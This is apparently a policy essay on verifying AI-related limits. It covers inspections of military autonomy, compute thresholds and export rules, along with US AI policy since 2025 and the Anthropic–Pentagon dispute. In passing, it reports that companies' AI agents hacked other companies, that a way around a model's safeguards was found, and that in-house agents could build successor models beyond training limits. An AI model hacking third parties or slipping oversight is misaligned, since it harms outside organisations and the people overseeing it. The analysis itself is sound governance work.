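Oversight of internal use looks fairly tractable because so few places need it. METR's visit took about half a person-year. Keeping a team of the same size all year at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 15 people. Proper monitoring would need more people, but a regulator or a few foundations could still afford it. Nuclear regulation is a useful precedent, since US inspectors work at power plants and see monitoring data in real time.

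OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). However, Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a six-week delay is substantial. A company may therefore be more willing to accept evaluators than a delay, especially if its rivals don't have to wait too.

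New York's financial regulator might be able to define "extensively" and ask for test data without another vote in the legislature. To continue the earlier example with invented numbers, suppose half of the frontier risk comes from internal use, such a rule would remove 5% of it, and the chance of compliance is 80%. A team would do as much good as the one working on a new frontier rule if it raised the chance of adoption by about 1.8 percentage points:

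0.00025 ÷ (0.70 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.018

Access to classified military programs is harder to get. An evaluator at an AI company can see most of the research with the company's permission, though defense work may require a clearance. In a classified program, someone with a clearance still needs an official reason to see the particular system. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had withheld evidence, but a cleared reviewer might not be allowed to reveal that a program exists. Congressional committees and inspectors general can investigate, but an outside policy team can't join them just by offering its expertise.

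When one of these companies sells a model to the armed forces, an evaluation before delivery may be the last independent check before the model goes onto a classified network.

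## What can be verified: weapons restrictions and limits on computing power

METR could study Anthropic because Anthropic gave it access. Rival governments rarely let each other inspect their armed forces, even when a verified limit would save both of them money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because often no inspection can reveal enough to show that a country is keeping an agreement without also revealing enough to help its rival attack it.

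Limits on autonomous weapons and limits on training compute are both hard to verify. Weapons limits are much harder, because a weapon's autonomy is in its software, while a large training run needs a building full of chips. But developers need fewer chips every year to reach the same capability, so the advantage of compute limits is shrinking.

### Why rivals refuse inspections

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country is tempted to build a weapon in secret and another watches for it. Let *p* be the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *d* the chance that the watching country detects an effort that hasn't succeeded yet. The weapon would gain the cheat *G* compared with getting caught, the attempt costs *k*, and the agreement is worth *S* to the two countries together. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the agreement can hold without inspections only if

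[*p* + *d* × (1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain. *p* is on the left too because a finished weapon also ends the agreement. Suppose *S* is 2, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. If the secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching country has to detect a third of unfinished efforts. If the chance is 20%, it has to detect 88%. Weapons that a country can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

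Closer monitoring usually means letting inspectors in, and what they learn could be useful in a war. So there is also a limit to how much a country can safely show. If its rival needs to see more than that to catch cheating, they can't make a deal. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing militarily useful, however strong the temptation to cheat.

The historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They never agreed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have checked whether they had. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed its low military stocks, which the navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

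Refusing an inspection can also look like guilt. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and inspectors would have seen how his guards protected him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

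The best precedent for AI is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The two sides settled for much narrower inspections, which included a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that a banned Soviet missile and a permitted one looked identical from outside but gave off different neutron signals. Soviet leaders had also become less worried about inspections by then, so the sensor alone doesn't explain the agreement.

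Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept. They are right about a model's aims, and probably about a weapon's autonomy. Computing power is different because it uses electricity, produces heat and needs specialized equipment.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tested a related theory on 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. Wide use matters because inspectors will see many other secrets.

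| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Nuclear fuel production: intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the bottom-right cell, which they call the "dead zone". A large AI data center is easier to recognize than military AI, but outsiders can't easily tell what its chips are doing, so it falls somewhere between the two cells on the right.

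Verification matters only if governments want an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must first be open to a deal, and that they don't seem to be today. More engineering work can't make them willing, but an opportunity could come suddenly. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. A verification method that takes years to develop would have to be ready before then.

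### What an inspector could learn about a weapon

Suppose a drone finds a vehicle, sends its operator a picture and waits for approval to attack. An engineer then changes one setting, and the drone attacks without waiting, though its body, camera and explosives are the same. An army could make this change to a thousand drones overnight and reverse it before an inspector arrived. In the model's terms, cheating is quick and the chance of detecting it is low.

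It is hard to tell from watching a drone in combat whether someone approved a strike, because the strike looks the same from outside either way. Radio silence suggests that a drone is operating autonomously, but an autonomous drone could also keep sending video to an operator who makes no decisions.

An inspector would learn more by reading the drone's software, but the inspector's government could then find out which shapes or heat patterns the drone looks for and build decoys or disguise its vehicles. The inspector also couldn't be sure that the drone would still be running the same software a week later. Inspecting the software used for nuclear command and control would expose some of a country's most closely guarded systems, which is one reason the pledges on human control didn't include inspections.

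Inspectors could check some things without reading the targeting software. The easiest to check is doctrine, the published rules for how an army uses its weapons. Outsiders can compare these rules with training manuals and with what soldiers do in exercises. The comparison reveals few of the army's secrets, but it shows only what the army tells its soldiers to do. Outsiders can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, but they can't tell whether an officer reviewed a particular target.

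Test records provide more evidence. A ministry could report how many times testers ordered a weapon to stop and how often it stopped, without revealing how it identifies targets. Perry World House points out that testing standards for commercial AI are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than classified programs. However, a ministry can choose which tests to disclose, and a full record would show an enemy when the weapon fails. Allies could probably share these records, but I don't expect Russia and Ukraine to.

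Sealed logs might help after a disputed strike. The weapon would record what its sensors detected, what it recommended, and when the operator approved the attack. Software would calculate a short code from the record, and the army would immediately send the code to a neutral body. Changing even one character of the record would produce a different code. If another government complained about a strike, the army could disclose only that record, and the neutral body could confirm that nobody had altered it.

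These logs would reveal little about other strikes, and they could expose passive loss of control. If an operator approved 60 targets at two-second intervals, nobody would believe that a person had considered each one. But the code proves only that the record hasn't changed, so an army could falsify it from the start with a program that pressed "approve" after a believable delay. Both governments would also have to trust the neutral body, which Coe and Vaynman consider a serious obstacle in practice.

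Governments can more easily verify limits on the number or type of weapons. After the Korean War, inspectors counted weapons at agreed ports, and a 1990 treaty limited when and where inspectors could count tanks and aircraft in Europe. A similar limit could apply to large uncrewed ships, submarines and combat aircraft. It would restrict how much damage a faulty or misaligned system could do, whether or not anyone had changed its settings. But it would also cover craft under close human control, and it would miss small drones, which often look like civilian models and can be produced in huge numbers.

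For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behavior instead of capabilities. For example, two navies could agree to keep uncrewed vessels a certain distance from each other's ships. Each could check this with its own radar, without inspecting any software. But a navy would discover a violation only after it had happened, perhaps too late to prevent a clash.

### How much computing power a model needs

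For the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, a common estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it is trained on. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations (6 × 5×10¹¹ × 3.3×10¹³).

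The estimate leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and gets rewarded for good results. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should include only those. A law based on training compute has to settle these details and define what counts as an operation, since chips can do less precise arithmetic about twice as fast.

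Suppose a chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. In a day it performs about 3.5×10¹⁹ operations. Finishing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would then take about 29,000 chips:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5×10¹⁹ × 100) ≈ 29,000

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the site would use about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A developer could hardly build such a site quickly and in secret, because buying the chips, connecting the power and installing the cooling would each leave evidence.

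### Ways to check a limit on computing power

Verification would naturally start with counting chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. An agreement could require each chip to be recorded at the factory and tracked to a data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that suppliers of other specialized equipment could help reveal undeclared sites. Companies and export officials already keep some of these records, but turning them into a register that rival governments trusted would take much more work, especially for chips that owners have already resold or smuggled.

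Satellites can also look for large data centers, and infrared images can show their heat. These technologies are mature, but they show more about what a site could do than about what it is doing. Electricity use gives a rough idea of how hard the chips are working. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this estimate becomes difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary ones.

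Inspectors could then visit the sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the designs of nuclear facilities, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes similar checks of data centers to find hidden rooms. Inspectors could also install cameras and monitor everything that goes in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of entrances as highly feasible within two years, partly because data centers already have fences and cameras, and partly because a US–Soviet arms treaty used similar methods. Like the missile sensor, these checks could show whether chips had moved without revealing how a company trains its models.

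Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange their results, but a finished model can answer questions on a much smaller group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would therefore let inspectors limit the connections between chips so that they could run models but not train large ones. If inspectors couldn't be sure how the chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off. Proving that a chip is off is easier than proving that it is doing something permitted, but few companies would want the expense of idle chips.

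On-chip mechanisms could reduce the need for visits. A chip might confirm its location, be unable to join a large group of chips without permission, or keep a record of its work that its owner can't forge. These mechanisms would reveal the least to inspectors, but they're the least mature method. A government that owned a chip could take it apart, and one design flaw might let the government defeat the mechanisms on every chip of that type. Chips already in use would need other checks until their owners replaced them.

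Most of these sites belong to companies, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms own the sites and the armed forces don't use them. Inspections would also be easier with fewer owners. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) discusses a forecast that the two companies will soon control most of the world's usable computing power. If they do, inspectors could monitor a large share of it by dealing with only those two companies.

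Data centers still contain secrets worth stealing. Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish evidence that might help other developers, and it would presumably be more cautious with inspectors sent by China. Armed forces also run models in data centers and would want their sites exempted, but a large exempt site would be an obvious place to train a banned model. Verifying a limit on computing power could therefore raise the same problem as inspecting weapons, especially if governments took over frontier development.

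A national regulator has a much easier task than an international inspector. It can demand records, question employees under oath and fine a company for lying, and the company has less reason to fear that the regulator will help an enemy. The difficulties described here mostly affect limits that must reassure a rival government.

### How quickly a limit goes out of date

The biggest problem for computing limits is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, the estimate comes from measuring how quickly the best models have improved, then using data on training compute to separate the contribution of better software from that of more computing power.

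The next table applies this rate to the earlier example. The last column uses a fourfold gain instead.

| Time from now | Operations for the same capability | Chips for 100 days | Power | Chips if the gain is only fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW | 29,000 |
| One year | 1.7×10²⁵ | 4,800 | 7 MW | 7,200 |
| Two years | 2.8×10²⁴ | 800 | 1 MW | 1,800 |

A 40-megawatt site is hard to hide, but 800 chips could fit into part of an ordinary data center. Better detection would help only for a while. If inspectors could find every hidden site above 20 megawatts, the run in the example would escape detection after about five months. Lowering that threshold to 5 megawatts would extend the time to about 14 months. A developer could also spread the chips over several sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes decentralized training as a challenge for finding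 hidden sites, but says whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still work.

The figure of 800 chips may be too low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson's invented example is a technique that makes a very large run four times as efficient but a small one only 1.1 times as efficient. A secret project with a few hundred chips might therefore gain less than the companies that discovered the technique. It would also have to learn about the technique, and companies try to keep their best methods secret. Even so, a fourfold gain over two years would leave just 1,800 chips to find.

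Recent disclosures suggest that this problem already exists. Anthropic's chief science officer said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, says outsiders generally overestimated how much computing power the company used. McCandlish also says a 10²⁶-operation threshold alone would miss some capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

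Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, as Anthropic has proposed since June, would make up for only about 15 months of progress at sixfold gains a year. Diplomats would find it even harder to keep up, because if they took two years to negotiate a limit, a developer could at that rate get 36 times as much from the same number of operations.

The disclosure also shows that outsiders can learn little from public information. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for international agreements that rely on checking computing power. One commenter, who had made detailed estimates for an earlier series of Claude models, now guessed that Anthropic had used the equivalent of 25,000 H100 chips instead of 50,000. An agreement will need more than public estimates if a well-informed observer can be off by a factor of two.

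According to the same reply, the damage depends on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities need. The claim is only about "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A limit could still slow the leading developers, because 29,000 chips can train a much more capable model than 800 can with the same methods. But if today's best models are already dangerous in the wrong hands, a limit might keep them out of reach of a small secret project for only a year or two. Another commenter reasonably concluded that a pause in development couldn't last as long as its supporters had hoped.

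A limit could instead be based on a measure closer than chip counts to what models can do, and so to the danger they pose. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms reduce the loss just as more chips do, so they wouldn't make this limit out of date as they would a limit on chips. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, and an inspector would need access to the model to check the company's figure, which would expose more secrets than counting chips.

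### Renting chips abroad

Chip counts also don't show who is using the chips. A Chinese company can train a model remotely in a Malaysian data center, and inspectors who counted every chip in China would miss that training run.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and a new rule extends the restrictions to this kind of remote access. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, would stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centers in other countries. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting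 GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's top speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Training the model in the earlier example on 760 chips would take more than ten years. But if efficiency improves sixfold each year for two more years, it would take about 106 days, so a threshold that looks very strict today could allow training a model with the same capability by the end of 2028.

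Companies may also look for ways around the rule. Data centers that share work count as one, but a customer might rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centers. The requirement applies only when an exporter has "knowledge" of the use, and customers can hide their ownership. The rule requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to make diversion harder, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

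License applications could give American officials a better record of where chips are and who uses them. That would help if the United States and China ever agreed on a limit, but it would not be enough. China couldn't learn from the records how American companies use their own chips. It would also hesitate to give inspectors a full list of its chips while the United States was looking for suppliers to cut off. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which the information that proves compliance could also help a rival.

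The rule also formally removed earlier controls on model weights, most of which the government had already stopped enforcing. A developer can send a trained model's weights abroad far more easily than it can send chips. An inspector could confirm that no chips had left a building and still not know that someone had sent out a copy of the model.

### Computing power for research and for running models

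A limit on the size of one training run covers only a small part of what a frontier developer does. The run in the example would cost about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The run would cost about 0.35% of a year's spending at that rate. Much of the rest goes to experiments and to running models for customers.

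Running models matters for loss of control because developers use models as agents inside their own companies. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or about 10¹² operations for the example model. If the 29,000 chips ran at full training speed, they could produce nearly 12 million tokens a second, enough for about 230,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. Chips are usually much less efficient at producing text than at training, but even at a tenth of that speed, the site could run about 23,000 agents. Those agents could work on the next model without breaking a limit on training runs.

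Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training a model from serving the public. A model in this stage of training spends much of its time attempting tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers. An inspector who saw thousands of small groups of chips producing text might not know which of the two they were doing.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, favors limiting the computing power a company can use for research. Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, compared with METR's 80%, because the company probably also gave its researchers more chips. The argument uses a simple model in which

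research progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this model, a tenth of the chips would allow about 35% of the progress (0.1^0.45), even if AI agents did much of the work. A tenfold increase in labor would slightly more than offset the reduction, so the limit would have to be tightened as agents improved.

Such a limit would also cover the experiments that make later models cheaper to train, which a limit on single training runs would miss. But inspectors would have to distinguish research from customer service, and a company could label research as product testing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies divide their computing power and having outside evaluators monitor the figures. Anthropic has started to publish some of these figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety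 Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the company's estimate that AI-driven work used about 12% of its research compute and safety work about 6% during one week in July 2026. One week of a company's own estimates is weak evidence of its usual practice, but an evaluator with access to its systems could check later figures.

### Which limits an inspector could check

The table assumes that an inspector represents a rival government or a body that both governments trust.

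| What an inspector wants to know | Weapons restrictions | Limits on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| How many are there? | Possible for large ships and aircraft, but not for small drones | Possible for large groups of chips, but difficult for a few hundred |
| Is anyone using them in a banned way? | Not from outside; internal logs could contain false approvals | Partly, from site access and limits on connections; reinforcement learning is harder to identify |
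| How quickly could someone cheat after an inspection? | Within hours, through a software update | Months to build a large new site; less time to rent chips or change how existing ones are used |
| What would an inspection give away? | Targeting methods and weaknesses | Mainly trade secrets, but military secrets at some sites |
| Can the inspector confirm that the AI has the intended aims? | No | No |
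| How will the task change? | More weapons will have software that can make them autonomous | The same capability will need about a sixth of the computing power each year |

The earlier example with invented numbers shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose that without verification, the chance of compliance with the military rule falls from 50% to 20%. The rule's value then falls from 0.0002 to 0.00008 of the total risk. Suppose also that a verified limit on computing power has an 80% chance of compliance but works for only two years, so it removes 15% of the frontier risk instead of 30%. If a team could raise the limit's chance of adoption by 0.2 percentage points, the limit would be worth about 0.00017, about twice as much as the military rule. If the team could raise that chance by only 0.1 points, because the United States and China would both have to agree, the two would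 be worth about the same.

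## How US policy since 2025 has changed both options

Almost every option discussed so far depends on the US government, which can adopt, block or abandon a rule. At the end of 2024 it had safety policies for both military AI and frontier AI, but nearly all were presidential documents that the next president could cancel. Donald Trump has since canceled most of them.

### What Trump inherited

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* It also led to the national security memorandum of October 2024, which told agencies to adopt frontier models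 quickly. An accompanying framework banned some uses and required risk assessments.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but did not rescind the memorandum until June 2026. Soon after the 2024 election, Frazier (2024), in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, predicted that the memorandum's substance would probably survive even if the document didn't. The prediction was right about the push to adopt AI, which has accelerated, but wrong about the bans and required assessments.

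| | Military AI | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| President's policy, end of 2024 | Adopt frontier models, with some banned uses and required risk assessments | Developers of powerful models must report safety-test results |
| President's policy, December 2026 | Adopt them faster; the earlier bans and assessments are gone | Voluntary reviews before release; a voluntary accord with six companies |
| Testing, end of 2024 | Senior officials review new autonomous weapons | The AI Safety Institute tests models by agreement with developers |
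| Testing, December 2026 | Reviews continue under a directive that Trump ordered the Pentagon to loosen | The institute's successor tests models by agreement with developers |
| Other limits, end of 2024 | Developers' terms of use | No state law specifically for frontier developers |
| Other limits, December 2026 | Pentagon contracts must allow "any lawful use"; Congress must hear about waived weapon reviews | California's SB 53, with New York's RAISE Act to follow in January |

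### From deregulation to company promises

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The announcement listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priorities, but not loss of control. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mainly about building data centers and removing regulation, but it also called for the center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and for research on making AI systems easier to understand and control.

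The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Federal law can preempt, or override, state law, but a president can't do this alone. It takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. SB 53 still took effect the next month.

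The greater threat to the state laws is now in Congress, where the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would suspend many of them for three years in exchange for licensed auditors. Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on how soon the auditors could start work and what they could make a company fix.

In 2026 the administration began to take more interest in what frontier models could do. Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, best explains the timing. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos to selected organizations for cyber defense. Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the cyber risk. Bessent then described the model as a "step function change" in abilities, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's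 Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. He also put the American lead over China at only three to six months, which helps explain why alarm about Mythos didn't lead to mandatory limits.

In late May the White House pulled back an executive order on frontier models, then issued a slightly modified version in June. Developers can choose to give the government access to a model before release, through a 30-day process with classified tests. The Cairo Review notes that the order rejects licensing, but that several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect early access regardless of its terms.

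The restriction on Fable 5 later that month showed how informal the system was. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards, and officials, agencies and companies then improvised a decision. Nobody had settled who had the authority to delay a model. Cloud providers are therefore worth talking to for a policy team, since they host the models and can get officials' attention quickly.

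It is harder to say how much public pressure contributed to the White House Accord in September. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked other companies, and more than 1,100 AI company employees had asked the government to act. Both probably increased the pressure on the White House to do something. But officials could also have been reacting to the hacks themselves, and the order of events doesn't show how much each contributed.

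The administration's dislike of regulation seems to have changed much less than its level of concern. At the accord's launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

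### The Pentagon's push for speed

Military policy has consistently moved toward faster AI deployment with fewer restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that pushed for rapid deployment of new models and required every AI contract to allow "any lawful use". The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

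The main American rules on autonomous weapons, in Directive 3000.09, are department policy, so on a plain reading of that exception, the board could waive the directive's reviews. Trump's June memorandum went further and ordered a rewrite of the directive, partly to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons went through the old reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders will struggle to tell what difference a new version makes.

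Congress has protected one small part of this system. A law summarized by AGORA requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of waiving the directive, with its reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The Barrier Removal Board can't set this law aside. But the Pentagon could avoid the notification requirement by rewriting the directive so that a weapon no longer needs a review, and therefore no longer needs a waiver.

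The administration has also asked Congress for about $54 billion for autonomous warfare, about 540 times the $100 million a year that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give the center that tests frontier models. Congress still decides how much to provide and can attach conditions. Reserving 1% of the full request for independent testing would provide about $540 million.

On September 30 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable from a November 30 memo that Vincent obtained. Officials should consult Congress by December 31 about the command's powers to buy equipment and act somewhat like a separate military service. The Pentagon should send Trump its choice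 of commander by January 7, and the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027.

Congress must authorize a new combatant command, so legislators could write testing and shutdown requirements into the law that creates it. But according to the memo, if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could then set up much of the command without accepting any conditions, so advocates of these requirements have less leverage than the need for a law suggests.

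### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic built them a version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon knew about these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and when it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. This account and most of what follows come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

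The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

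On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Biden had used the same law to make developers report their safety tests.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. A day later, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

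Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The results so far conflict.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Main law at issue | A procurement law about adversaries sabotaging national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the ban in March | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
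| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, without due process | The Pentagon had enough support for seeing a security risk |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had given up most of its technical case. It had first suggested that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin ruled that the government could choose its suppliers but couldn't use a security label to punish a company for criticizing it.

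The appeals court deferred far more to the Pentagon. When it refused to suspend the designation, it weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September the court held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that using Claude posed a national security risk.

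The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems for now, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

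### Terms of use as a limit on military AI

Anthropic's contract restricted how the military could use Claude, but the company had no technical way to enforce those restrictions. Once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic couldn't see what users asked it, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores either. If an officer had used Claude for something the contract banned, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a whistleblower or a journalist.

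The restrictions were also narrow. They ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, but not software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, and the military's Maven system reportedly ran Claude. So they did little about passive loss of control. They didn't require anyone to look for misalignment either, although keeping a misaligned model away from autonomous weapons would limit the damage it could do.

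The Pentagon reasonably objected to one part of the arrangement. A senior official said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. No army would want to depend on a phone call to a supplier during an attack, and voters can't remove a supplier's executives for a bad decision. A ban passed by Congress would avoid both problems and apply to every supplier.

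Competition is the other weakness. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from, and ChatGPT and Grok soon replaced Claude. If the Pentagon could choose among four developers, each with an independent 70% chance of keeping the same restriction under pressure, the chance that all four would keep it would be 24% (0.7⁴), and the Pentagon needs only one to give way. Anthropic's experience probably makes the others less likely to hold out. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and it argues that the appeals court's decision leaves any company open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

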